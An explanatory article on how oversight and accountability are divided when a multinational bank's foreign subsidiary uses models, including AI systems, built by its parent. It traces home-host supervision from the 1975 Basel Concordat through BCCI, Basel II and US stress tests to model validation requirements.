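# Who answers for an AI model built abroad by the parent and deployed by a local subsidiary

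## How a parent's AI model reaches a subsidiary abroad

Multinational companies often build or buy an AI system once, at headquarters, then deploy it in their foreign subsidiaries. Central development saves money and lets the group treat similar cases alike in every market. But the people who know how the system works are at headquarters, while legal responsibility for using it rests at least partly with the subsidiary, whose directors answer to their own country's regulator. When that regulator asks why the subsidiary refused someone a loan, the directors may have to explain a system whose code no one at the subsidiary has read.

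Insurers, hospital groups and manufacturers can all have subsidiaries that use an AI model built by a parent company abroad. Banking has the longest written record of this arrangement, because bank supervisors have worked since the 1970s on dividing the oversight of international banks between countries, and because they examine a bank's statistical models as well as its accounts. Most of the vocabulary comes from these supervisors.

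### Parent, subsidiary and branch

A parent is a company that controls other companies. A bank that wants to do business abroad can open a subsidiary or a branch, and the choice determines who has to vouch for its models. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors that writes common standards for international banks, gives the usual definitions in *Consolidated supervision* (2026). A subsidiary is a legally independent company wholly or majority owned by a bank. A branch has no legal status of its own and is part of the foreign bank.

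The Bank of England's *International banks*, a 2018 note for foreign banks considering setting up in Britain, lists what a subsidiary needs: authorisation from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, and its own capital, liquid funds, board, risk management and working systems. A branch has no separate capital or board, so the PRA looks at the whole bank's finances and asks its home supervisor for a view. If an American bank lent to Londoners through a branch, the company that built the lending model would also answer to the British regulator, whereas with a subsidiary, the parent would build the model and the subsidiary would answer to the regulator.

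The regulator in the parent's country, called the home supervisor, oversees the whole group. The regulator in the country where the subsidiary or branch operates, called the host supervisor, oversees the group's entities there. The Basel Committee calls these responsibilities "both complementary and overlapping", and the overlap can lead to disputes. Each supervisor also depends on the other for information. Before it is satisfied with a foreign-owned bank, Britain's PRA expects to learn about risks in the wider group and expects the group's other supervisors to cooperate, under its *SS5/21* (2021).

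### Why the subsidiary's directors answer to their own regulator

A subsidiary falls under the law of the country where it is incorporated. Banks that operate as subsidiaries must therefore meet the host country's legal and supervisory requirements, as the Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026) states, and home approval alone is not enough. A group that uses its own models to calculate its required capital may need the host supervisor's approval for the local company as well as the home supervisor's approval for the group.

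The PRA says a subsidiary's board must be capable of safeguarding the soundness of its own firm, though company law can seem to favour deference to the parent. British directors have a duty to promote the success of their company for the benefit of its shareholders, and a wholly owned subsidiary has only one, the parent. The PRA acknowledges that duty in its statement on the responsibilities of boards, but limits how far a parent can rely on it. In significant subsidiaries, the PRA wants an independent chair and a substantial independent presence on the board. It also considers it generally undesirable for the parent's executives to serve as chair, chief executive or finance director.

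International guidance is similar. Under the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), the parent sets group policy and subsidiaries broadly follow it, but a subsidiary's board should adjust any policy that conflicts with local rules or would harm the subsidiary's prudent management. The Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) dates the text to July 2015, before the current AI boom. The text covers group policies in general, which plausibly include a model that headquarters requires every subsidiary to use. The Committee's guidelines have no legal force by themselves, and national authorities apply them as they see fit, so the argument depends mainly on domestic rules such as the PRA's.

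A subsidiary's board remains responsible for an AI model that the subsidiary buys from headquarters. Regulators call buying services from another company in the same group intragroup outsourcing. Under the PRA's statement on outsourcing, *SS2/21*, these purchases carry the same requirements as purchases from outsiders, and boards "cannot outsource their responsibilities". The PRA lets a firm meet some of the requirements more lightly where it has real control over the supplier, but notes that a firm may have less control over its parent than over a company it owns. An off-the-shelf machine-learning model may count as a product rather than outsourcing, but the PRA still expects equally robust controls where the stakes are equal.

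### An invented example

In this hypothetical case, an American bank supplies two AI systems to its British subsidiary, which lends to households.

The American bank's staff built the scoring model and trained it on the bank's past loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The subsidiary uses the estimate to decide whom to lend to and at what price.

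The assistant answers customers' written questions about fees, accounts and missed payments. It runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which the American bank licenses from an AI laboratory. The laboratory trained the model and runs it on its own computers. The American bank wrote the model's instructions and connected it to documents about the bank's products.

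If a validator in London has a question about the scoring model, they can call the colleague in the United States who built it. For the assistant, the subsidiary's agreement is with its parent, and the parent's contract is with the laboratory. A question about how the laboratory trained the model therefore has to go through the parent, which does not know the answer either. One advantage of this arrangement, which the PRA recognises, is that a large group can bargain harder with a supplier than a small subsidiary could. However, the group may not bargain for the things a British regulator will ask about.

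Can the British subsidiary validate such systems, meaning independently check that they work for its purposes and find out where they stop working? And if one fails, does the subsidiary, the American bank or the laboratory answer for it?

### What each part of validation needs to see

The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies in April 2026, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The guidance does not cover generative AI, but this division is useful for the assistant too. The PRA lets a subsidiary draw on its parent's validation under certain conditions, but the subsidiary still needs to know what a full validation would contain.

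Conceptual soundness concerns the assumptions developers made, the data they chose and the tests they ran while designing the model. For the scoring model, a validator would ask which borrowers' data the American bank used, from which years, and what it counted as a default. Many American homeowners have mortgages with a rate fixed for thirty years, while British borrowers commonly face a new rate every few years, so a pattern that held for American borrowers when interest rates rose may not hold for British ones.

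Answering such questions requires documentation, and preferably the data and code. Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, the documentation should let an independent expert understand how the model operates, identify its main assumptions and limitations, and replicate its results. For a product from an outside vendor, the PRA asks only for enough detail to validate the firm's own use of it. The Federal Reserve accepts that, for some models, studying the theory may be less practical than comparing the model with others or using techniques that show how the inputs affect an output.

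Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what later happened. The subsidiary can do this without seeing inside the model, because it has the outputs and outcomes for its own customers. Suppose the British subsidiary makes 10,000 loans to which the scoring model gives an average default probability of 2 percent. It should expect about 200 defaults. If it sees 300, the model is underestimating British risk, and by far more than chance would explain if borrowers default independently. The subsidiary can then multiply every estimate by 1.5, an adjustment called an overlay, which changes the output but not the model itself.

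Because the overlay multiplies every estimate by the same number, it does not change the order in which the model ranks applicants. If the model confuses safe British borrowers with risky ones, the overlay does not correct the error. Errors are also hard to detect in a small portfolio. With 200 loans the subsidiary would expect four defaults, but it would see six or more about one time in five even if the model were perfectly accurate. A subsidiary that lends little may wait years before it has enough data to judge the model. It also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

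The assistant has no default rate to measure its accuracy by, so someone has to decide what a correct answer is, draw a sample of conversations, and grade them against the subsidiary's terms and British rules. The subsidiary's staff are better placed to do this than anyone at headquarters, but the work is slow and the sample will tend to miss rare, serious errors.

Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks after launch, because customers, products and markets change. The PRA lists several tests for this, including comparison with alternative estimates, tests of the model's stability, and a review of how past adjustments performed. Monitoring requires a steady supply of outputs and outcomes. It also requires notice of any change to the model, a need that is easy to overlook. If average scores jump in March, the cause may be a new kind of applicant or a new version of the model, and a subsidiary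 that does not know which version it is running cannot tell which.

### Four kinds of control a subsidiary may lack

People often say that a local company "has no control" over the parent's model, which can mean at least four things: it cannot see inside the model, cannot retrain it, cannot decide when it changes, or cannot refuse it. Each causes a different kind of harm. In the invented example, the four apply as follows.

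| Kind of control | Scoring model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of code, weights and training data | The American bank has it and could share it | The laboratory has it; the American bank does not |
| Ability to retrain | The American bank | The laboratory; the American bank can rewrite the instructions and documents around the model |
| Control over when the model changes | The American bank | The laboratory for the underlying model, the American bank for the rest |
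| Right to refuse | The British board, at least on paper | The British board, at least on paper |

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. A subsidiary that can only send inputs and read outputs, without seeing the weights, code or training data, has black-box access. It can still do outcomes analysis but will find it harder to assess conceptual soundness. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may keep code, data and methods proprietary, but maintains that the principles of model risk management still apply. Seeing inside a model also helps less with some models than with others. A competent analyst can read a scoring model with thirty inputs, but would learn very little from a frontier model's weights about why the assistant misquoted a fee. A description of the training data, including how much of it is British, might help more.

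A subsidiary that cannot retrain a model may find a fault that it cannot fix in the model itself. It can add an overlay, narrow the model's use, or ask headquarters for a new version and wait. The assistant does not produce a number that an overlay could multiply, so the closest equivalent is a filter that blocks certain topics or passes the customer to a human. A subsidiary can sometimes retrain a model without having full access to information about it. If the American bank had chosen a model whose developer publishes the weights, the subsidiary could train it further on British material without seeing the original data.

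Control over timing matters because a validation applies to one version of a model. When a model changes materially, the PRA expects a comparison of the old and new outputs against actual outcomes, so the subsidiary needs advance notice and a period when it has both versions. The parent does not always have an incentive to provide either. Suppose British loans are 5 percent of the group's total, and a new scoring model cuts errors by 10 percent in America but raises them by 30 percent in Britain. If error rates were equal to begin with, errors across the group fall by 8 percent, so headquarters sees an improvement and releases the model. In the assistant's case, the laboratory may replace or retire a version on a schedule that suits its customers as a whole, and the American bank may have little more warning than its subsidiary.

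In principle, the right to refuse the model is the clearest right the subsidiary's board has. The board has a duty to adjust harmful group policies, and the PRA also expects firms to consider restricting a model, or prohibiting it for particular purposes, when validation reveals significant deficiencies. In practice, the right is useful only if the subsidiary has another way to assess borrowers. If it dismissed its credit analysts and retired its old scoring method when the American model arrived, refusing the model would mean it had to stop lending. The PRA warns firms against becoming "empty shells" that can no longer meet the conditions of their authorisation, and a bank in that position is at least partway to becoming one. The parent, as shareholder, can also ordinarily replace directors who refuse, which a regulator that wants independent directors must take into account.

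## Home and host supervisors divide the oversight of banks and their models, 1975 to 2007

The division of oversight between home and host supervisors began with the Basel Committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), later known as the Concordat. Like the Committee's other guidelines, it had no legal force. The supervisors rewrote it in 1983 and toughened it in 1992, after the failure of a large bank that none of them had fully supervised.

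### Branches and subsidiaries under the Concordat

A branch of a foreign bank fails when the bank fails, so the home supervisor is the natural one to judge whether the branch is sound. A subsidiary can fail while its parent survives, and the 1975 Concordat made the host supervisor primarily responsible for overseeing its solvency.

That let a parent use a subsidiary in a lenient country to lend more on the same capital, as the Basel Committee described in its work on consolidated supervision. Suppose a bank has 80 of capital and its home supervisor requires 8 for every 100 of assets, so it can hold 1,000 of assets. It lends 960 at home and invests the other 40 as capital in a subsidiary abroad, where the host supervisor requires only 4 per 100. The subsidiary lends 1,000. Each bank meets its own supervisor's rule, but the group has lent 1,960 on 80 of capital, or about 4 per 100.

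The remedy was consolidation, which means assessing the whole group together. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the 1975 text and made a subsidiary's solvency a joint responsibility. The host supervisor assesses the subsidiary as a separate company under local law, while the home supervisor assesses whether it is endangering the parent. The Committee accepted that consolidation might extend the home supervisor's reach, but insisted that it did not reduce the host's duties.

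Host supervisors were mainly responsible for overseeing the liquidity of both branches and subsidiaries, meaning their ability to pay debts as they fall due, because the host knows the local money market. For branches, the Committee called this only an initial presumption, since head office often controls a branch's cash directly.

The Committee also said that a home supervisor that doubted the host's supervision should extend its own oversight or discourage the bank from staying in that country. A host that doubted the home supervisor could attach conditions to the bank's business or, if its law allowed, forbid that business. The Basel Committee still lists the 1983 text as current.

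### BCCI and the minimum standards of 1992

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed how little a host supervisor could learn from a home supervisor with no local banking to examine. Its holding company and one of its main banks were chartered in Luxembourg but did no banking there, according to *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on BCCI. Its other home, the Cayman Islands, did not regulate the banks it licensed. The managers ran most of the business from London. The Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries, including Britain, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (1992), the British parliamentary record.

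Because BCCI's British business was a branch, Luxembourg's supervisors were mainly responsible for its solvency, but they could not supervise the group as a whole. In 1988 supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland set up a "college" to coordinate their work on BCCI, and others joined later. In July 1991 supervisors closed most of the bank. It owed creditors more than £10 billion, according to Leighton's *Rounding up the black sheep*, an article for the trade publisher Risk.net.

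Lord Justice Bingham, who led the British inquiry, blamed the fraud on the people who committed it, but he also found that the Bank of England had relied for too long on Luxembourg to take the lead, according to a government statement in Hansard. If BCCI had run its British business through a subsidiary, the Bank would have shared responsibility for its solvency from the start. That might not have exposed the fraud. The minister in the Commons debate said that Bingham had stopped well short of suggesting the outcome would necessarily have changed if the Bank had acted differently.

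The Basel Committee responded with conditions on entry in its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992). Under these standards, every international bank should have a home supervisor capable of overseeing the whole group. A bank needs the consent of both home and host supervisors before it opens abroad, and the two must first agree that each may gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory. If the host finds that any condition is unmet, it should either refuse entry or admit the bank and supervise the local operation itself on a stand-alone basis.

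This was a large change for branches, since a host could no longer assume that a competent supervisor was watching the parent. It was a smaller change for subsidiaries, because the host already shared the job of supervising them. The host now had to assess the home supervisor's powers and record as well as the bank.

In 1992 the Committee also noted that large groups increasingly managed an activity from one place, with little regard for which legal company it belonged to or where head office was. This would matter more once banks began to use models. It said home and host supervisors should therefore check whether the Concordat's division still suited the case and, if not, agree on another. If neither raised the question, both were taken to have accepted the usual division.

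### One model, many approvals

Supervisors require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on owners before depositors. Basel II, the Committee's capital agreement of June 2004, let banks calculate much of that requirement with their own models if supervisors approved. For credit risk, banks could use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default, such as those the scoring model in the invented British example produces. For operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, errors and failed systems, they could build a model under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA).

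Basel II applied to a banking group as a whole and again to each internationally active bank within it. A group with subsidiaries in ten countries might therefore need eleven approvals for one model. Banks had faced the same problem on a smaller scale when the Basel Committee let them use their own models for market risk in 1996.

The Basel Committee published *High-level principles for the cross-border implementation of the New Accord* in 2003, before Basel II was final. Under these principles, the home supervisor would oversee the group's use of Basel II, have the final say on its consolidated figures, and organise cooperation between supervisors. Where a group managed risk centrally, the host supervisor could rely entirely on the home supervisor's approval work. Where a subsidiary used different techniques from the rest of the group, or ran a worldwide business line itself, the host supervisor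 might be better placed to lead. Supervisors should avoid repeating each other's validation.

The Committee stated explicitly that hosts kept their legal duties under these principles. A host might have to reject a method for the subsidiary that the home supervisor had approved for the group, either because the host's own law required it to or because the home supervisor was not overseeing the group effectively. The principles could reduce the number of examinations, but each host still had to make its own decision.

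To make that decision, a host supervisor needs information, most of which is at headquarters. The Basel Committee's *Home-host information sharing for effective Basel II implementation* (2006) distinguished facts, which the host should normally be able to get from or through the subsidiary, from judgements, such as another supervisor's examination report, which only that supervisor can give. If the subsidiary does not have a document, it should get it from the parent, and it should also arrange access to the staff who know the method. The home supervisor could share the relevant parts of the bank's application, a summary of its own assessment, an account of what it had examined and any conditions attached to its approval.

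The Committee wanted hosts to rely on this work as far as possible and to run extra tests only in limited or rare cases. But it admitted that a home supervisor may skip the assumptions behind a local version of a model because they are immaterial to the group. In the invented example, an American supervisor could carefully approve the scoring model without looking at how it treats British borrowers whose mortgage rate is about to change. The host would need to know about that gap, so a description of what the home supervisor did not examine can be as useful to it as the approval.

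By 2006 the largest retail bank in several countries was a foreign-owned subsidiary, and a subsidiary that is minor to its parent can be vital to its host country. The Committee expected much of the exchange between supervisors to happen in supervisory colleges, which it described as working groups of a bank's supervisors, formed when needed. Some of the hosts most dependent on a subsidiary might not be regular members, and the Committee asked regular members to keep them in mind.

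### Should the subsidiary hold 8 or 14?

Operational risk turned the division of oversight into a dispute about capital. In a hypothetical group, the companies would need 175 units of capital in total if each were measured alone. The group's model gives a total of only 100, because a huge fraud in one company and a ruinous systems failure in another are unlikely to happen in the same year. The difference of 75 is called the diversification benefit.

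One subsidiary needs 14 when measured alone. If the parent divides the 100 in proportion to the stand-alone figures, that subsidiary's share is 14 × 100/175 = 8.

If a fraud costs the subsidiary 12, it can absorb the loss with 14 of capital, but with 8 it is 4 short and its depositors depend on its foreign parent to send the money. In a bad year the parent may not have the money to spare, and the parent's own supervisor may prefer that it stay at home. The host supervisor therefore wants the subsidiary to hold 14.

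The parent argues that 8 is enough because the group already holds capital against the risk. If every company held its stand-alone figure, the group would tie up 175 against a risk it measures at 100. One host can insist on 14 at little cost to the group, because the parent can move 6 from elsewhere and still hold 100 in total. The cost becomes large when all the supervisors insist on stand-alone figures, and each has the same reason to do so.

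The Basel Committee's *Principles for the home-host recognition of AMA operational risk capital* (2004) accepted the host's factual premise. Experience had shown that capital is "generally not freely transferable within a banking group", least of all under stress and across borders. From there the Committee proposed a compromise that it called the hybrid approach:

| | Significant subsidiary | Other subsidiary |
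|---|---|---|
| Capital in the example | 14 | 8 |
| How the bank gets the figure | Its own stand-alone calculation | A share of the group's figure |
| Diversification it may count | Among its own businesses only | Across the group, if the host is satisfied |
| Who must agree | The host, for the local requirement | Home and host, for the method of sharing out |

A subsidiary may count its own diversification. For example, if its branches alone need 9 in capital and its card business alone needs 8, it may hold 14 instead of 17. It may not go below 14 by counting diversification with companies elsewhere in the group. A host supervisor that had agreed to the 8 could still demand more under its general power to review a bank's capital, if it thought the figure too low for the risks.

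The result therefore depended on whether the subsidiary was "significant", a word the Committee did not define. The Basel Committee's *Principles for home-host supervisory cooperation and allocation mechanisms* (2007) made host supervisors the "ultimate arbiters" of which subsidiaries were significant, although the Committee did not intend large numbers of them to need a stand-alone calculation. A parent that wanted the figure of 8 also had to quantify the diversification benefit, here 6, show that it had a way to move capital to the subsidiary, and set out in a policy when it would do so. The subsidiary's board had to understand and support the method.

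I think the host won on the point that mattered, since a host that wanted 14 could call the subsidiary significant.

The parent got relief for its smaller subsidiaries, where a separate calculation is hardest. Large operational losses are rare, and a small company may never have had one that it could use to estimate future losses.

The Committee also allowed a group to keep its specialists in one place and let subsidiaries use its data and estimates, adjusted for local circumstances, provided that the local board and the host supervisor knew enough about the method to judge whether the result suited the subsidiary. A subsidiary's board now faces a similar task with an AI model from headquarters. In 2007 there was little practice to learn from, because very few supervisors had yet seen a serious method for dividing the group's figure among its subsidiaries.

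### The argument over a single lead supervisor

Banks wanted one supervisor to approve a model for the whole group. The Global Treasurer's *Basel II* (2005) reported their complaint that they would have to repeat the same validation for each host supervisor. An interviewee at a large British institution expected to use the group model at group level, stand-alone calculations in a couple of subsidiaries and a standard formula in the rest, because a model for some subsidiaries was "simply unworkable". Duplication also burdens supervisors. Few of them have many people who can examine a bank's model in detail, and ten teams reading the same documentation will mostly find the same faults.

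The Risk.net editorial *Home-hosting gets a roasting*, published soon after the Basel II text appeared, held that both sides of the home-host argument were right. *EU regulators look to strike right home-host balance*, also from Risk.net, reported that the issue was beginning to "fray nerves" among EU regulators, and that some European federalists wanted a single supervisor for the continent in place of 25 national regimes.

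The host's first objection is that it, not the home supervisor, must answer to depositors and politicians if the subsidiary fails. The home supervisor also oversees the whole group, so it may not spend time on an error in a subsidiary that makes up 2 percent of the group, even if that subsidiary makes a third of the host country's loans. BCCI's collapse had shown the risk of a host leaving the lead to another supervisor.

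There was also the practical objection that the lead supervisor might not be ready. When the United States delayed Basel II, Risk.net pointed out in *Timetable chaos* that an American bank might want to use the new models in its European subsidiaries before the Federal Reserve was formally ready to validate them. European supervisors would then have to validate the models themselves.

The case for a single lead supervisor is strongest for a model's design, which is the same everywhere and needs one good examination. The host has better evidence of how the model performs on local customers, so the case for a single lead is weakest there. Supervisors can divide the work this way without much trouble, but the final decision is harder to divide because someone has to approve or reject the subsidiary's use of the model.

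### The European joint decision

The EU gave the final say to the home supervisor in Article 129 of *Directive 2006/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). Article 20 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the Capital Requirements Regulation, kept the same procedure.

An EU parent bank and its subsidiaries apply together for permission to use a model. If the parent is a financial holding company, its subsidiaries apply jointly. In both cases the application goes only to the consolidating supervisor, which oversees the whole group and is usually the home supervisor. The consolidating supervisor forwards it to the subsidiaries' supervisors.

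The supervisors then have six months to agree on whether to grant permission and on what conditions. The six months start when the consolidating supervisor has a complete application. If a document is missing, they start on the day it arrives, under the detailed rules on the *Joint decision process*. If the supervisors agree, they make a single decision with full reasons, which the consolidating supervisor gives to the bank.

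If the supervisors cannot agree, the consolidating supervisor decides alone. It must take account of the others' views and reservations, but its decision binds them, and they must apply it in their own countries. Under the 2006 directive as first adopted, that decision was final. A later amendment, which the 2013 regulation kept, lets any of the supervisors refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that has coordinated national bank supervisors since 2011, before the six months are up. The consolidating supervisor must then wait for the EBA's decision, which is due within one month, and conform to it.

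A home supervisor that wins by default has little reason to compromise in the fifth month of talks. The threat of referral for an outside decision gives it one. Even so, the host's position is much weaker than under the Basel Committee's principles, where it could refuse a group model for its own subsidiary.

Under the same article, the home supervisor's decision on a model does not limit the host's power to set special liquidity requirements. When a group wants favourable treatment for cash moving between its own companies and the supervisors cannot agree, the subsidiary's supervisor decides. The Committee had similarly favoured the host on liquidity in 1983.

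The procedure is still in force, with a narrower scope. The EU has replaced internal models for operational risk with a standard formula, as the EBA (2025) explained when it revised the rules. Those models were the original subject of the quarrel over 8 and 14. Joint decisions continue for models of credit risk, market risk and counterparty credit risk, which is the risk that the other side of a trade defaults.

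*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2338* requires the consolidating supervisor to forward an application within ten days. Material changes to an approved model go through the same procedure, so a parent cannot get one version approved and then give its subsidiaries a very different one without applying again. The European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest euro area banks, both parents and subsidiaries, since 2014, so there is often no second supervisor who could disagree.

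Supervisors outside the EU have no vote. The consolidating supervisor may invite one to contribute if the group will use the model in that supervisor's country, and it annexes the contribution to its own assessment. Britain has been in this position since it left the EU, and the British version of Article 20, *Joint decisions on prudential requirements*, no longer contains the paragraphs on joint decisions.

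As Young (2021) explained in *IRB models*, the PRA proposed its own criteria for models that British groups' foreign subsidiaries had built to satisfy foreign supervisors. A model that met the host's rules but not the PRA's could not count towards the group's capital in Britain, so some groups would need two models for the same loans. The home supervisor was declining to rely on the host, while many hosts had themselves become less willing to rely on others after the financial crisis of 2008.

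## Host regulators require local control of models, 2008 to 2022

### Why hosts stopped relying on the home supervisor

In September 2008 Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in New York, and its London subsidiary, which depended on the parent for cash, went into administration the same day. Three weeks later the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed. It had collected savings under the name Icesave through branches in Britain and the Netherlands, so Iceland's supervisors were mainly responsible for its solvency. Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not pay, and the British and Dutch governments compensated the savers.

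American supervisors had a written policy of relying on foreign ones. From 2001 the Federal Reserve excused a foreign bank's American holding company from its own capital requirements if the parent was well capitalised. In 2008 the Federal Reserve was still refining how its examiners assessed a foreign bank's combined American operations, and it did not require the bank to put them under one company. Congress ended the capital exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, and gave the holding companies until July 2015 to comply.

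The crisis also weakened the case for trusting headquarters' models. Many large bank holding companies had only a limited ability to identify, measure and control their risks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2015* (2015). A host regulator that accepted a group model because the home supervisor had approved it could misjudge the same risks.

### Effective challenge under SR 11-7

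In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models. The guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7, applied to every institution the two agencies supervised, including the American subsidiaries of foreign banks. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies replaced it with guidance that supervisors do not criticize institutions for failing to follow.

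The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. The agencies wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. They were thinking of a single bank, but each of these poses a different problem for a subsidiary that receives its models from abroad.

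Incentives are better when the people reviewing a model are separate from the people who built it. A subsidiary's staff are separate from headquarters, but they may still have little reason to complain, because model users seldom question a result that benefits them. For example, if the managers of a lending subsidiary earn bonuses on new loans, they are unlikely to notice that the group's model approves too many.

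As the agencies use the term, competence includes technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. In a multinational group, the technical skill tends to be at headquarters and the familiarity with the business in the subsidiary.

Influence is the hardest for a subsidiary to acquire. It comes from explicit authority, standing within the organisation and the support of senior management. The agencies suggested looking for cases in which a validation had changed a model or its use as evidence of influence. A subsidiary's validator may be free to criticise the group's model but have no authority over anyone who could change it.

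The agencies let people other than local staff do some of the work. Developers could carry out some validation if an independent party reviewed it critically. A bank could also hire outsiders if someone inside the bank could understand and evaluate their results. If group validators count as outsiders to the subsidiary, which seems a fair reading, the subsidiary needs at least one person who can tell good validation from bad.

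SR 11-7 also described the risk of a group sending a model abroad. A sound model can be dangerous outside the environment it was designed for, and the agencies noted that banks create this risk deliberately when they apply existing models to new markets.

The agencies modified the process for models whose inner workings the bank cannot see. The vendor should explain the design, supply test results and state where the product may fail. The bank should find out what data the vendor used and whether they resemble the data on its own customers. Because it may not get the code, it may have to rely more on benchmarking against other models and on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs slightly and watching the output). It should then run outcomes analysis on its own results. The agencies also wanted the bank to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to plan for losing the product, since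 a vendor can end a contract or go out of business.

Bahrain's central bank, the CBB, set stricter requirements for the models that banks use to calculate capital. Under a rule marked April 2008, with wording from Basel II, a bank must meet every documentation requirement even if the vendor says its technology is proprietary, and both the vendor and the bank have to satisfy the supervisor. The American approach lets a bank use an opaque model if it tests the model more and relies on it less. This is more practical for the thousands of minor models a large bank runs, but it leaves examiners to judge when the extra testing is enough.

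### A local holding company for foreign banks

In February 2014 the Federal Reserve adopted a rule requiring large foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under a single American company, called an intermediate holding company. Most had to do so by July 2016. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) applies the requirement to foreign banks with at least $100 billion of assets in the United States, including at least $50 billion outside their branches. The branches stay outside the holding company.

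Before the rule, a foreign bank could own an American retail bank, a securities dealer and a leasing company separately, each reporting to a different department at headquarters. The rule put all of them under one local company, whose directors answer for them. The same regulations set capital, risk management, liquidity and stress testing requirements for foreign banks with large American operations.

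The rule also settled, for the United States, the older dispute over whether a subsidiary may rely on capital held elsewhere in its group. The Federal Reserve required the capital to be held in the country, and it used a dollar threshold instead of the Basel Committee's undefined term "significant" subsidiary.

Such a company also had to submit its capital plan to the Federal Reserve every year. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Plan and Stress Test Rules* (2014) covered how these companies entered the annual review, whether the parent formed a new company or designated one it already owned. Several foreign banks already had American holding companies large enough for the review, and those companies entered first.

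### The stress-test objections to Santander and Deutsche Bank

The review, known as CCAR, had a quantitative and a qualitative part. In the quantitative part, the Federal Reserve projected each company's losses and income over nine quarters of a severe recession and checked whether its capital stayed above a minimum percentage of its assets, weighted by risk. In the qualitative part, examiners judged whether the company's own methods for estimating its risks and capital needs were reliable. A company that failed either part could not pay dividends or buy back shares without permission.

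The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) and *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2016* (2016) show that every foreign-owned company that failed in those years did so on qualitative grounds, with capital well above the minimum.

| Company and year | Lowest ratio under stress | Minimum | Stated weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC North America, 2014 | 6.6% | 5% | Governance, internal controls, estimates of revenue and losses |
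| RBS Citizens, 2014 | 9.0% | 5% | The same, and whether loss estimates suited the scenario across business lines |
| Santander Holdings USA, 2014 | 7.9% | 5% | Governance, controls, risk identification and management, information systems, assumptions and analysis |
| Santander Holdings USA, 2016 | 11.9% | 4.5% | Risk measurement and monitoring, stress testing, controls, governance and oversight |
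| Deutsche Bank Trust Corporation, 2016 | 30.1% | 4.5% | Risk measurement, stress testing, data infrastructure |

Bank of America passed the Federal Reserve's 2014 capital review with a capital ratio of 5.3 percent, after reducing its planned payouts. Santander's American company failed with a ratio of 7.9 percent because the Federal Reserve doubted the process behind its capital plan.

Santander and Deutsche Bank were also the only two firms to fail in 2015. Banking and Finance Law Daily (2015) reported that the Federal Reserve found "widespread and critical deficiencies" at Santander and "numerous and significant deficiencies" at Deutsche. Deutsche Bank (2015) replied that the unit held less than 5 percent of its global assets, was the only first-time participant that year, and would keep a ratio of at least 28.6 percent in a severe recession. None of these points contradicted the objection.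 Although the unit looked minor to its parent, it was on the list of firms the Federal Reserve supervised most intensively.

Santander conceded more, with its American chief executive, Scott Powell, accepting in Santander Holdings USA's *Statement on Results of the Federal Reserve's Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review* that capital planning, stress testing, controls, governance and oversight all needed further improvement. Deutsche's American subsidiary failed the review again in 2018 over its capital planning controls (Lawther, 2018, *German Bank Fails Second US Stress Test; Other Lenders Fall Short*).

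In its published reasons for these results, the Federal Reserve did not identify a model imported from Madrid or Frankfurt as the cause. Inexperience explains part of the pattern. McCarthy and Khan pointed out in *CCAR results surprise analysts* that every company that failed on qualitative grounds in 2014, except Citigroup, was a foreign-owned newcomer. Yet three other foreign-owned companies passed that year, and six passed in 2016, so foreign ownership did not prevent a subsidiary from meeting the standard.

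Citigroup's failure involved the same problem from the parent's side. In this case the objection came from the home supervisor, the Federal Reserve, which criticized, among other things, Citigroup's ability to project revenue and losses for material parts of its global operations. Headquarters did not understand some of its foreign businesses well enough to model them.

The penalty mattered because it affected the parent. A host supervisor has no authority over a foreign headquarters, but it can stop the subsidiary from paying it dividends. In some cases the immediate effect was limited. Deutsche's unit had not asked to send any capital to its parent in 2016, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Santander, Deutsche Bank* (2016), and Santander's already needed permission under a separate agreement. Even so, the penalty meant that a parent could lose dividends if it failed to give its subsidiary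 adequate staff and systems.

### When the supplier is the parent

In December 2015 the Federal Reserve issued letter SR 15-18, which set out its expectations for models used in capital planning. The letter applied to the largest intermediate holding companies from January 2017. Each company had to review the conceptual soundness of every model before using it, or tell the model's users that it had not. It also needed benchmark models to check its main models.

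Under the letter, a company should validate a vendor's model much as it would its own and confirm that the vendor's data suit its business. The Federal Reserve's *Sensitivity Analysis and Assumptions Management*, in an appendix, also calls for the company to confirm that the key assumptions are transparent before using the product. If they are not, the company should limit its use of the product or combine it with another method.

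The Federal Reserve wrote these passages for "vendor or other third-party" products, and a parent company is not obviously either. Regardless of how the parent is classified, the American company's board had to receive information about its models and their weaknesses, and the Federal Reserve generally expected the company to estimate losses from its own data. If the company used external data, it had to show that the data resembled its own portfolio and adjust for differences. The letter does not call a parent's Spanish loan records external data, but a subsidiary that uses them to predict losses in Texas faces the same question of whether they resemble its own portfolio.

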